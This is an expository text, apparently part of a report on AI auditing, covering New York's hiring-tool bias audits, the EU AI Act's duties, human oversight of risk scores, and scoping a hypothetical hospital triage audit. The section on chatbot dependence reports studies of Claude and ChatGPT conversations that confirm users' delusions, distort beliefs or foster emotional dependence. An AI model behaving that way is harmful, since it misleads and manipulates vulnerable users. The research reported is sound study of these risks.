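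The city's rules allow this. An employer may rely on an audit that uses other employers' data if it has given its own data to the auditor, or if it has never used the tool before. In one of the department's examples, an employer has three years of data, enough for a statistically significant audit of its own, and may still choose between that data and a pool that includes it. Employer A could therefore lawfully publish either 0.67 or 0.82. The employers in the pool need not have used the tool for the same kind of job. The published summary must state the source of the data, but the rules don't require a separate result for each employer.

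Real records from the vendor pymetrics show the same effect. Pymetrics scored applicants on how they played online games and recommended some of them to employers. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Across all applications, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. When the paper analyzed each position separately, as US guidelines do, 10.6% of the positions that could be tested had a ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants and a statistically significant gap, even after correction for multiple testing. About a quarter of Black applicants' applications went to these positions.

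The study covers the years before New York began enforcement, and only about 40% of applicants reported their race. Still, it is strong evidence that an average can look fair while particular jobs have a problem. It also shows how much a deployer can affect a tool it didn't build. Pymetrics trained a separate classifier for each client on the gameplay of at least 50 of the client's current employees, and the client influenced the result mainly by choosing those employees. In an earlier study funded by pymetrics, outside researchers inspected seven of its models and found that the company had constrained them during training to avoid this kind of disparity. Bommasani and colleagues still found disparities among actual applicants.

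Pooling can also make a fair employer look unfair. Suppose employer C passes half of its applicants and employer D passes a tenth, and each treats men and women identically. If 300 men and 100 women apply to C, while 100 men and 300 women apply to D, the pooled pass rates are 40% for men and 20% for women, a ratio of 0.50. The gap arises only because more women applied to the more selective employer. The auditor needs results for each employer and job to tell these cases apart.

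There is a good argument for letting employers pool their data, because a small employer may have too few applicants for a reliable result, and a new customer has none. But a small employer could publish both the pooled figure and its own, with a warning about the sample size. This would take little extra work, because the auditor already has the employer's data.

### What else the ratio leaves out

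Even an employer that uses only its own data can publish a figure that doesn't reflect how its applicants fared. For a tool that scores people, the city's calculation uses the share of each group that scores above the median, whatever pass mark the employer sets. In the invented example of the vendor with a threshold of 50 and the employer with a threshold of 85, the median score is about 50, so the city's method would give a ratio near 0.96. The audit would report the employer's actual ratio of 0.60 only if the auditor treated the tool as one that selects people.

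Missing data can also change an audit's result. Auditors must report how many applicants' sex or race is unknown, but leave those applicants out of the ratios. Suppose a tool passes 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.90, and another 200 applicants didn't state their sex. If those 200 were 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of the men and 30 of the women passed, the true ratio is 0.75. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) examined 116 published audits and concluded that many tools could violate the four-fifths rule once they allowed for missing data. They couldn't say how many did, because nobody has the missing answers.

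A ratio for one step may also miss what happens at another, and the rules don't specify whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole decision process around it (*From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, 2024). *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency in Barcelona, found no statistically significant gender gap in hiring, with women making up 51.5% of registrants and 49.8% of hires. But the agency shortlisted women for mid-salary jobs at 0.79 times the men's rate and for full-time jobs at 0.76 times, and salary gaps persisted in 15 of 20 sectors.

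The study argues that an audit under New York City's law would have cleared the agency. That is slightly overstated, because the city's definition of a selection rate covers every step at which a tool moves people forward, including shortlisting. But the rules don't require separate results by salary or working hours, so an auditor who did only the minimum would average together jobs with different pay and hours.

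Some auditors do more than the minimum. BABL AI's criteria for this law, set out in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), also cover governance and risk assessment.

### Compliance and enforcement

Few employers have published audits. Groves and colleagues found 19 in the first months, five of them from vendors or developers, which the law doesn't require to have an audit. By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had found 44 reports covering 116 audits. Their search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central register. Employers had sometimes replaced the previous year's report with a new one at the same web address. The reports covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

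The number of posted reports doesn't show how many employers are breaking the law. *Applied and Filtered* cites a search in which only 5% of 391 "covered" employers had posted a report, but the searchers couldn't tell which employers the law covered. An employer with no report might not use such a tool, might not give it enough weight for the law to apply, or might be in breach. Wright and colleagues, who searched early on, called this ambiguity "null compliance". Of the 386 impact ratios they found, 96% were above 0.8. The tools may be fair, but employers with poor results also had the strongest reasons to pool their data, decide that the law didn't apply to them or stop using the tool.

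The New York State Comptroller published the main official review in December 2025, covering enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper, the review called the city's enforcement "ineffective". The city department had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and where employers had posted the results. The department relies mainly on complaints, but 75% of the staff's test calls to the city's hotline were misdirected, and the hotline told one caller to complain to the employer.

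*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, describes the city's reply. The department said it had no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to check annual audits, use the city's technical experts and ask for demonstrations of tools, but declined to search proactively for employers breaking the law or to fully investigate the problems the Comptroller had found. Timko and Schmidt work for a consultancy that sells these audits, so they have some interest in telling employers to expect stricter enforcement.

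The rules seem likely to stay as they are for now. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026), which runs to June 2027, includes no plans for rules on hiring tools.

Local Law 144 doesn't require an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.67 to do anything about it, but other laws may still make the result costly. In December 2025 New York State wrote into its human rights law that a practice can be discriminatory because of its effect, whatever the intent. According to National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*, this largely confirmed what state courts already accepted, but it came after President Trump told federal agencies to give such cases low priority. A published audit could help an applicant bring a claim, which gives employers another reason to prefer a pool that produces a higher ratio.

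Vendors may face claims too. In Mobley v. Workday, an applicant alleges that Workday's screening software discriminated against older people. According to National Law Review's *AI Employment Law*, a federal court let claims against Workday proceed in July 2024 on the theory that it acted as the employers' agent. The court hasn't found that Workday discriminated. If the agency theory succeeds, a vendor with no audit duty in New York could still be liable for what its tool did for each customer, and would then want separate audit results for each customer.

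### How the EU divides the duties

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places duties on the companies that supply an AI system as well as on the employer that uses it. The Act defines a "provider" as a company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. A "deployer" uses a system under its own authority for non-personal purposes. The Act has separate rules for providers of general-purpose models.

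The EU AI Act lists software for filtering job applications or evaluating candidates as high-risk. It exempts some listed systems that don't materially influence a decision, but not those that profile individuals, as CV-screening tools ordinarily do. An employer therefore couldn't avoid the high-risk classification by reducing the score's weight from 40% to 30%, though that might take the tool outside New York's rules.

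| Role under the AI Act | In the hiring example | Main duties | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | Developer | Document the model, inform companies that build on it, and publish a summary of its training content; test and reduce risks if the model is among the most powerful | The European Commission's AI Office supervises; outside evaluators have a role under the voluntary code of practice |
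| Provider of a high-risk system | Vendor | Manage risks, use suitable data, keep records, design for human oversight, test accuracy and assess conformity before sale | Vendor assesses itself |
| Deployer of a high-risk system | Employer | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the tool, use relevant input data, keep logs, and inform workers and applicants | No routine outside assessment |

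Some deployers must also assess a high-risk system's effect on people's fundamental rights before first using it. This duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. A public employment agency like Barcelona's would have to do this assessment, but an ordinary private employer would not.

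The division leaves a gap between the model and the product. Davis and colleagues criticize the Act for concentrating on the risks of general-purpose models rather than the systems built from them, and for giving little guidance on where in a system an audit should take place. Their criticism applies less to hiring tools, whose vendors have a full set of duties because of what the tools are for. The vendor of a general office assistant built on the same model would have far fewer duties.

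### When a deployer becomes a provider

A deployer can take on the provider's duties without meaning to. Under the Act, this happens to anyone who does one of the following:

- Puts their own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. A contract can share out the duties differently.
- Makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, and it remains high-risk. A modification is substantial if the provider didn't plan for it in the original conformity assessment and it affects compliance or changes the system's intended purpose.
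- Changes the intended purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

An employer that moves the pass mark from 50 to 85 probably remains a deployer, if the vendor's instructions allow for different pass marks. An employer that retrains the tool on its own past hires may become a provider, unless the vendor planned for this. In the pymetrics arrangement, the vendor built a classifier from data on each client's employees, so the vendor would presumably remain the provider. An employer that uses a general-purpose chatbot to rank CVs could become the provider of a high-risk system without changing any code, because it has given the chatbot a new purpose.

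When a deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system, the original provider stops being the provider of that particular system. The original provider must still supply the information and technical access that the new one reasonably needs, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its product into a high-risk system. This matters to an auditor because an employer that becomes a provider has to produce technical documentation for a tool it may barely understand.

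Davis and colleagues note that it remains unclear how significant a modification must be to trigger legal duties. The Commission's 2025 guidelines give an indicative threshold for general-purpose models, under which a company that modifies someone else's model becomes its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training. An employer that fine-tunes a large model on its hiring records would fall far below that threshold, but it could still become the provider of the hiring system, because the test for systems depends on the tool's purpose and compliance, not on computing power.

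### Who needs an outside assessor, and from when

The Act requires few high-risk systems to go to a "notified body", an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to assess conformity. Vendors do their own assessments for hiring tools and most other listed uses, such as education and credit scoring. Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, need a notified body if the provider hasn't fully applied the relevant harmonised standards or common specifications. Products covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, need one if that law requires a third-party assessment.

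New York requires an independent auditor but little more than a set of ratios, which an employer may calculate from other companies' data. The EU requires much more from the vendor but lets the vendor declare its own compliance. An EU employer that wants independent evidence would have to commission an audit or require one in its contract with the vendor. The employer would also need its own selection rates, because the vendor assesses the product before sale.

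The duties for high-risk systems haven't started yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026 to listed uses, including hiring, and a year later to AI in products under EU safety law. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), it moved the dates to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products. The duties of general-purpose model providers, however, have applied since August 2025. Until December 2027, an auditor who checks a hiring vendor against the high-risk rules can report on how well it has prepared, but not on whether it has met a legal duty.

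## Are users part of what is assessed?

The EU's AI Act will require employers to name competent people to oversee hiring tools. An auditor can easily check that an employer has done this, but to learn whether the oversight works, the auditor has to find out what the recruiters overseeing the tool do when its score is wrong. That makes the recruiters part of the system being assessed.

Users and affected people can have two other roles in an audit. They may act as assessors, for example when members of the public test a product for bias, or be the people the audit should protect, such as job applicants. Each role calls for different evidence. An auditor can't learn how users behave just by asking for their opinions, and may know nothing about the applicants even after studying staff closely.

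### Following or overriding a score

Suppose two employers use the same CV-screening tool, and at each it wrongly rejects 50 good applicants. Recruiters at the first employer reread every rejected CV and reinstate 40 of the 50, while recruiters at the second never open a rejected CV. The tool produces the same output at both, but 10 good applicants miss out on an interview at the first and 50 at the second.

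An auditor cannot tell from the override rate alone whether staff are using their own judgement. Police in most of Spain use VioGén, a system that scores the risk that a man will attack a woman again. Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) cites a 2014 finding that officers left the score unchanged 95% of the time, and concludes that they were relying on the system instead of their own judgement. That may be true, but officers who thought carefully and agreed with 95% of the scores would produce the same figure. The auditor also needs to know whether staff override wrong scores more often than right ones.

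A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, made that comparison possible. Staff on the county's child-protection hotline decide which reported families to investigate. Since August 2016, they have seen a score from 1 to 20 for most calls, based on the predicted risk that a child will enter foster care or be reported again. If the foster-care score is 18 or more, they need a supervisor's approval not to investigate. For a time, the software miscalculated some inputs, so staff sometimes saw the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with what staff had done.

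Staff investigated 66% of the cases that the tool marked as mandatory, but only 57% of those it had marked by mistake. Some of the wrongly marked calls may have justified a visit anyway. Staff were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. They could do this because they had heard the call and could look up the family's records themselves. De-Arteaga and colleagues question whether staff hired later, who have never worked without the tool, would catch as many errors.

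Staff decisions also changed the racial gap in investigations. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) estimated that if the county had simply followed the tool, it would have investigated 67.9% of Black children and 50.0% of white children, a gap of 17.9 percentage points. Staff who used the tool investigated 50.2% and 43.1%, a gap of 7.1 points. An auditor who tested only the score would therefore have greatly overstated the gap that families experienced. But the gap was 7.8 points before the county introduced the tool, so staff mostly kept the tool from widening it.

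The same research shows that accuracy comparisons can reverse when the data are corrected. Stapleton and colleagues first found that the tool alone was more accurate than staff using it, by 51.0% to 46.5%. After the county sent them corrected data, staff were more accurate, by 50.4% to 48.4%, and the researchers withdrew any claim about which was better.

### A trial with child-protection teams

The Allegheny studies compare decisions with scores or with the agency's own records. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, measured what happened to the children in a randomised trial. The trial took place in a Colorado county where teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. For 17 months from November 2020, the researchers randomly assigned each newly reported household to a group whose risk scores teams could see or a group whose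 scores were hidden. The score, from 1 to 20, predicted whether the agency would place a child in foster care within two years. Teams didn't have to look at it, and it came with no explanation.

The trial covered 4,681 children, whom Grimon and Mills followed through hospital records from the whole state:

- Children whose teams could see the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries.
- An index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations. The p-value was 0.046, just inside the usual cut-off of 0.05, so chance remains a possible explanation.
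- Teams investigated about the same share of families in both groups, but they chose different families. They did not simply investigate more of the children with high scores.
- Teams wrote down the score in at least 73% of the discussions in which they could see it. Their notes suggest that it drew their attention to changes in a family's circumstances.

A test of the tool alone would have produced its AUROC of 0.76 but no information about injuries. For legal and practical reasons, the trial couldn't include a group in which the algorithm decided by itself, so the finding that staff with the tool would outperform the algorithm comes from statistical estimates. The tool's lead designer also co-leads the research programme that includes the trial. The researchers reduced the risk of bias by registering the trial in advance and using hospital data that the designers didn't have.

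Few auditors will be able to run a trial like this, but they can combine cheaper methods.

| Method | What an auditor can learn | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Watching staff or reading meeting notes | When they consult the tool and what they discuss | Behaviour when nobody is watching or taking notes |
| Override rates | How often staff depart from the tool | Whether they were right to |
| Interviews | What staff understand and why they trust the tool | Habits they don't notice |
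| Usage logs | Patterns across many people | What people do away from the screen |
| Randomised trial | Whether access to the tool changes outcomes | Whether the result holds in another workplace |

Interviews and observation can explain numbers such as override rates. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) describes research in which Allegheny's call screeners received very little information about how the tool worked, thought it unreliable, and made a collaborative "game" of figuring it out. A good override rate could come from skilled staff or from staff who distrust everything the tool produces, and a manager would need to respond differently to each.

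### Dependence on a chatbot

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) found conversations in which users asked Anthropic's Claude to word romantic messages 50 to 100 times or more. The users appeared to send the messages almost unchanged and came straight back for the next one. An evaluator who graded each draft separately might find nothing wrong with any of them, since drafting one difficult message probably helps the user. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) argues more generally that tests with a single question and answer miss behaviour that builds up over a long exchange.

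Sharma and colleagues, several of whom worked at Anthropic, used AI models to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement, or lead the user to hand over important personal decisions. About 0.076% had severe potential to distort beliefs, for example by confirming a user's delusion. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations would have 76,000 of these a day. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of these three problems, compared with under 1% in software development.

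These are rates of potential harm. The researchers found signs of actual harm to beliefs, such as users acting on a false belief, in 0.048% of conversations. They regard this as a lower bound because someone who regrets following a chatbot's advice may never tell the chatbot. Classification errors could make the rate of potential harm too high. If the classifier wrongly marked one conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would make up about two-thirds of the 0.076%. More than 95% of the classifier's ratings fell within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, which isn't precise enough to rule this out.

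For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), Phang, Lampe and colleagues at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million conversations, collected 4,076 survey responses and tracked about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode for three months. They also ran a 28-day randomised trial with 981 people. The heaviest users reported more signs of emotional dependence and less contact with other people. The trial varied the model and the instructions to participants, but the link with heavy use is a correlation, so heavy use may make people dependent, or people who are already lonely may chat more. A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations, so an auditor using a small random sample could miss most of these users.

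### The case for leaving users out

Auditors have traditionally excluded real users to keep control of their tests, according to *Why am I seeing this* (2024). Excluding them makes some sense, because a company can't fully control its customers and it seems unfair to fail a product because someone ignored the instructions. But an auditee does control much of what shapes its users' behaviour. Allegheny County chose to require a supervisor's approval for some overrides, and the Colorado county trained its teams not to decide on the score alone. An auditor can judge an auditee on choices like these without blaming it for everything a user does.

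Users' reactions to a chatbot can also feed back into the product. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm. Developers commonly train models on human preferences, so a company that doesn't consider itself responsible for users' behaviour may still be training its next model on it.

Privacy is a harder obstacle. Sharma and colleagues could examine only single Claude conversations, so they couldn't see a user's reliance grow from week to week. Phang and colleagues linked conversations by the same user but stored only the classifiers' labels, not the text. Both teams depended on data the developer already held. Even METR couldn't repeat the Claude study, because its access at Anthropic excludes customer data. A third party would have to either ask the developer to run its questions on the data and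 trust the answers, or recruit volunteers to share their conversations.

User behaviour also changes after the audit. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of advertising on TikTok, lists low reproducibility and short-lived results among the weaknesses of current algorithm audits. Sharma and colleagues found that moderate and severe potential for harm increased in user feedback data between late 2024 and late 2025, but couldn't tell whether the models, the users or the mix of people giving feedback had changed. Auditors should therefore date any finding about users and repeat the work. Models change too, so changing behaviour isn't a reason to leave out users in particular.

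Tests with simulated users are cheaper and easier to repeat than tests with human participants. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025) used simulated users to test how far chatbots behave like people over several turns, then checked the results once with human participants. This method can show how a chatbot behaves but not whether a person becomes dependent on it, because a simulated user has no life outside the conversation to neglect.

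*Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* (2026) proposes studying interaction where it is part of the ability in question, without turning every evaluation into an expensive simulation. Auditors could similarly study users where a conclusion depends on them. They don't need to study ordinary customers to test whether a model refuses to explain how to make a weapon, but they can't support a claim that a chatbot doesn't encourage emotional dependence unless someone has followed real people for long enough to find out.

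### Users and residents as assessors

People who use a product every day sometimes find faults that professionals miss. *Everyday algorithm auditing* (2021) named this activity, and *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) reports that expert audits often fail to find serious problems that users notice soon after release. Experts may not know where to look, or may lack the experience to recognise a result as insulting or unfair. *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023) compares four user-driven audits on Twitter and treats them as a new kind of third-party audit. ISO would probably class some of them as second-party because the assessors are customers.

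Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bias Detection*, tested how well lay people can do this. They gave each of 110 online participants up to three descriptions of government decision systems, from a set of 13 that included housing allocation and immigration fraud detection. Participants rated how risky a mistake would be, named the groups that might suffer, and chose which group developers should focus on to limit bias. Before starting, they watched a video on AI bias and read a worked example attributed to a fictional social worker.

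On a five-point scale, participants rated mistakes in immigration fraud detection at 4.33 and in optimising renewable energy at 3.20. Their ratings rose by only 0.14 points for each step in the researchers' own severity scores. About 81.5% named at least one group that the researchers considered at risk, but on average they found only 52% of the expected groups. They usually noticed race and national origin, but often missed age, gender and parental status.

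Most participants reasoned from values and circumstances instead of a single measure of fairness. Nearly three-quarters disagreed that AI should base decisions only on objective data, and 79% wanted systems to take people's backgrounds into account to address past inequalities. Their principles weren't always consistent, since about half also agreed that algorithms should focus only on their main goals, without considering people's needs. Noticing that a group was at risk didn't always lead participants to prioritise it. They named veterans as potential victims more often than they chose them as a priority for developers, and did the opposite with socioeconomic status.

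Eric's example may have steered participants towards questions of inequality, as the researchers acknowledge. The scoring is also a problem because it counted any group that wasn't on the researchers' list as a false positive, and one of the main arguments for lay auditors is that they notice what experts overlook. Participants judged short descriptions, not working systems, and most probably had no personal stake in them. The study is good evidence that lay people can raise relevant concerns after a brief introduction, but weak evidence about what they would find in a real audit.

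A newer tool brings affected people into audits of actual products. According to the University of Glasgow's *Research project launches free tool to make AI safer and more trustworthy* (2026), the organisation that starts the audit describes its system in plain language and invites users and affected people. Each participant identifies possible effects, chooses ways to measure them, and gives the system a pass or a fail. The organisation then collects the results and decides what to do. Participants therefore have real influence over the criteria, but the organisation chooses whom to invite. A company wanting an easy pass could invite its most satisfied customers.

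### The people the audit should protect

The people affected by a system may never operate it. Eticas calls the women whom VioGén scores the system's "end-users", although police officers run it. The women also supply its data, because officers turn their answers into 35 risk indicators, each marked present or absent.

Spain's interior ministry never gave Eticas access to VioGén's data, so Eticas worked with a survivors' foundation to interview 31 women who had been through the process. More than 80% described problems with the questionnaire. Some had answered it in shock soon after an attack, and one had an anxiety attack during the questions and went to hospital. About 35% never learned their score. An auditor who checked only the formula would have taken the answers as given. Eticas goes too far in treating these problems as proof of poor or biased data in 80% of cases, because an officer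 can record the right answer to a confusing question. The foundation's network may also include a larger share of women with bad experiences than the population VioGén serves.

Eticas also examined public court records of women killed by partners or former partners between 2009 and 2019 in the regions where VioGén operates. Of the 126 who had gone to the police, 71 had no protection order. Protection orders reflect judges' decisions as well as scores, so these records can't establish that the tool failed. Another 347 victims had never filed a report, and VioGén had never scored them. Even a perfect test of the scores would exclude these women, who made up 73% of the deaths.

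## How does an auditor draw the boundary, step by step?

Auditors decide who and what a result covers when they write the scope, before they test anything. Gaps like the one in VioGén's coverage are also settled at this stage. AI auditing has no agreed procedure for setting the scope, but an auditor can assemble one from software safety, sustainability reporting and research on evaluation reports.

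In this invented example, a hospital has spent three months trying out a triage assistant in its emergency department. A nurse types in a patient's symptoms, and the assistant reads the patient's age and vital signs from the hospital's records. It suggests one of five urgency categories, which the nurse can accept or change. A vendor built the assistant on a general-purpose model that it buys from a developer. The regional health authority pays for the trial and wants an independent audit before it decides whether to continue. The hospital commissions the audit and is responsible for how it uses the assistant, so it is both client and auditee. The health authority relies on the result.

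### The claim and its readers

At the first meeting, the hospital asks the auditor to confirm that the assistant is safe. The vendor offers the model's high score on a benchmark of medical exam questions as evidence.

Khlaaf argued in *Trail of Bits's Response to NTIA AI Accountability RFC* that auditors should assess verifiable claims, not performance on accepted benchmarks. She was answering a US government agency's questions in 2023 on behalf of Trail of Bits, a security company. She would use benchmarks only as evidence for a particular claim, because a benchmark may be too narrow for the claim or unrelated to it. For example, a model's exam score might show that it knows the signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but not whether a busy nurse using it will notice a patient who has sepsis.

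The auditor therefore asks what the health authority needs to know. The authority mainly worries that seriously ill people will wait too long because a nurse put them in too low a category. After some discussion, the hospital makes a claim the auditor can check, that nurses using the assistant give too low a category to fewer than 5% of the adults who need one of the two most urgent categories.

Khlaaf wants claims that someone can be held accountable for, so the hospital has to adopt this one as its own even if the auditor helped word it. The health authority sets the 5% limit. Khlaaf warns that if regulators and lawmakers don't set limits, the companies with an interest in deploying the system will.

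The claim is about the category the nurse finally chooses, because a cheaper test of the assistant's suggestions alone wouldn't show how often nurses correct them.

### What goes inside the line

The auditor next lists the components and who controls each.

| Component | Who controls it | Evidence the auditor can get | Inside the boundary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model | Developer | Version name, published documents, and its answers through the assistant | Only as it behaves in the assistant |
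| Instructions and software around the model | Vendor | Full text, change log, the vendor's test records | Yes |
| Transfer of age and vital signs | Hospital | Records compared with readings from the monitors | Yes |
| Screen settings | Hospital, within options the vendor offers | Settings file | Yes |
| Nurses' decisions | Hospital | Logs, training records, observation | Yes |

*SoK* (Patel, 2026) describes how badly drawn boundaries cause failures under the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. If the boundary is too broad, the vendor has to produce evidence about components it doesn't control, and the evaluation stalls. If it is too narrow, the certificate leaves out parts that customers rely on. Patel's test is "can we produce evidence for everything inside this line?" He worked at a single laboratory and doesn't estimate how often each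 failure happens, but the test carries over well to AI products. Neither the hospital nor the vendor can produce evidence about how the developer trained the model, so the training stays outside the boundary, and any conclusion about the model in general would be an abstraction error.

Patel also warns about functions that a vendor excludes from the evaluation by assuming that something else will handle them. For example, a security vendor might state that the customer's own directory will check passwords, so nobody tests whether it does. In the hospital, it would be easy to assume that a trained nurse will catch the assistant's mistakes. The health authority's decision depends on whether nurses do so, and the auditor can get the evidence, so the nurses' decisions belong inside the boundary.

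Because the vendor is not the auditee, the hospital needs a contract that gives the auditor the change log and advance notice of updates.

### Operating conditions

The claim still needs limits on where and for whom it holds. Automated driving engineers call these limits the operational design domain. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) quotes the industry's definition, the conditions under which a driving system "is specifically designed to function". These conditions can include weather, place, time of day and type of road.

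*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) extends the idea to AI in general. A car that drives itself safely on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or in snow. Similarly, aviation authorities approve a particular aircraft design and have no standard test for vehicles of every kind. In her view, assessing a general-purpose model without a defined use is intractable because it has too many possible applications. She wants a separate risk assessment for each intended use and proposes five categories for describing that use.

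| Khlaaf's category | The triage assistant |
|---|---|
| Application | Suggesting a category at the first assessment, not diagnosing or discharging patients |
| Users and other people involved | Trained triage nurses; patients aged 18 or over who walk in |
| Vector, the route by which harm can arise | Typed notes, transferred vital signs, the model, the screen |
| Protected characteristics | Age, sex, disability, pregnancy, ethnicity, language |
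| Assets | Patient records, staff time |

If the hospital later uses the assistant to write discharge letters, it needs another assessment, even though the software is the same.

Operating conditions also cover what the hospital permits. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) gives the example of a robot that can navigate a crowded hospital corridor but is not allowed to at certain hours. Once the robot acts outside its permitted conditions, no later guarantee about its behaviour holds. The hospital allows the triage assistant only for adults, so a good result for a child would not support the claim, even though the assistant might handle children's symptoms well.

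The assistant can still end up operating outside its written conditions. Guidance from the University of York on automated vehicles calls for evidence that the vehicle detects when its conditions no longer hold and then reaches a safe state, for example by handing control to a driver. If developers can't provide enough assurance within the defined conditions, they may need to narrow them. The auditor can enter test records for children and patients with missing vital signs, and check that the assistant declines to make a suggestion and tells the nurse to triage without it.

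Experts usually write the operating conditions by hand, though *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) proposes deriving them from data. The hospital's records could reveal conditions that the experts forgot, such as how many patients need an interpreter. But the records cover only conditions in which the assistant has already been used, so somebody still has to decide where its use is safe and permitted.

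### Which risks are material

The auditor can't test everything that might go wrong, so they choose the material risks, meaning those where a finding could change the health authority's decision. Sewandono (2023) drew on sustainability reporting for help in choosing, in *Auditing Artificial Intelligence*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology. Companies writing sustainability reports also face many possible topics, disagreement among the people affected, and few settled rules.

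Sewandono interviewed three AI auditors at one large accountancy firm and merged 14 published frameworks into a list of 245 questions under seven themes, with some questions under more than one. In the proposed procedure, the auditor:

- learns about the client, the system and the people with a stake in it
- chooses whose perspective to take
- asks people in that position to rank the themes
- puts the questions under the highest-ranked themes to the client.

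A company writing a sustainability report chooses its own topics and can leave out those on which it performs badly. Sewandono gives every scoping step to the auditor so that a client can't similarly limit the audit to its system's known strengths.

Sewandono tried the procedure on Public Eye, a camera system that counts people in busy parts of Amsterdam. Twenty people in one of the monitored areas ranked the themes, and the top three were privacy, transparency and fairness. Sewandono kept those three, judging that two would be too shallow and four too broad. The exercise ended with a list of questions, because the city would take part only under a contract that let it approve the findings. The exercise shows that an auditor can follow the procedure, but not that the procedure picks the right risks.

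Relying on people's rankings could easily lead an auditor to the wrong risks in an emergency department. Technical robustness and safety missed the top three in Amsterdam, and accountability came near the bottom, perhaps because many people needed an explanation of it. If patients in a waiting room answered in the same way, an auditor who followed their rankings would drop the risk that the assistant misses a heart attack. The auditor should use the rankings to add risks to the list, and never to remove one that could kill someone. As a check, the auditor can use Khlaaf's method, which is to rate each hazard by its probability and severity, and to consider every category of the operating conditions even where nobody perceives a risk. Missed emergencies would stay on the list because they are severe, even if they are rare, while the auditor could leave out spelling mistakes in the assistant's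 explanations, however common.

AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, a report on a pilot scheme in Singapore, also points out that errors are less tolerable in a clinical application than in a customer service chatbot. It adds that connecting a model to existing data and processes creates more points at which it can fail. The transfer of vital signs is therefore material in the hospital, because a wrong heart rate could mislead both the assistant and the nurse.

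Suppose that patients tell the auditor they worry about people who need an interpreter. The auditor agrees that this risk is material, but has to work out whether the test can support a conclusion about it. About 130 adults walk in each day, or about 4,000 a month, and perhaps 400 of those need one of the two most urgent categories. The auditor can be 95% confident that nurses rate fewer than 5% of such patients too low only if there are 12 or fewer of these errors among the 400. Suppose 60 of the 400 needed an interpreter. Even with no errors among them, the upper limit on the true error rate would be 4.9%, and a single error would raise it to almost 8%. The auditor can publish the figure for these patients but shouldn't promise a conclusion about them.

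A longer test would help, but it would take more of the doctors' time. Two senior doctors have to review the notes of all 4,000 patients, because that is the only way to find urgent cases that a nurse missed. At three minutes a patient, this takes each doctor 200 hours.

### Versions, exclusions and expiry

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a structured record of an audit's context. Its checklist includes the exact version assessed, the components included and left out, any tools or extra software, the auditor's access, the time and people available, and who chose and paid the auditor. An auditor can also use the checklist before the work starts, but a scope can record only the access that the auditee has promised. The final report has to record the access that the auditee gave.

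In the hospital, the auditor writes down the versions of the assistant and the model, the vendor's instructions and the screen settings. The timing of the suggestion matters because nurses who see it before they choose a category may follow it more often than nurses who see it afterwards. The vendor agrees not to update the assistant during the test month. If the vendor has to fix a security fault, the auditor starts the count again or reports the two versions separately. Patel describes how a new build during an evaluation can invalidate weeks of evidence.

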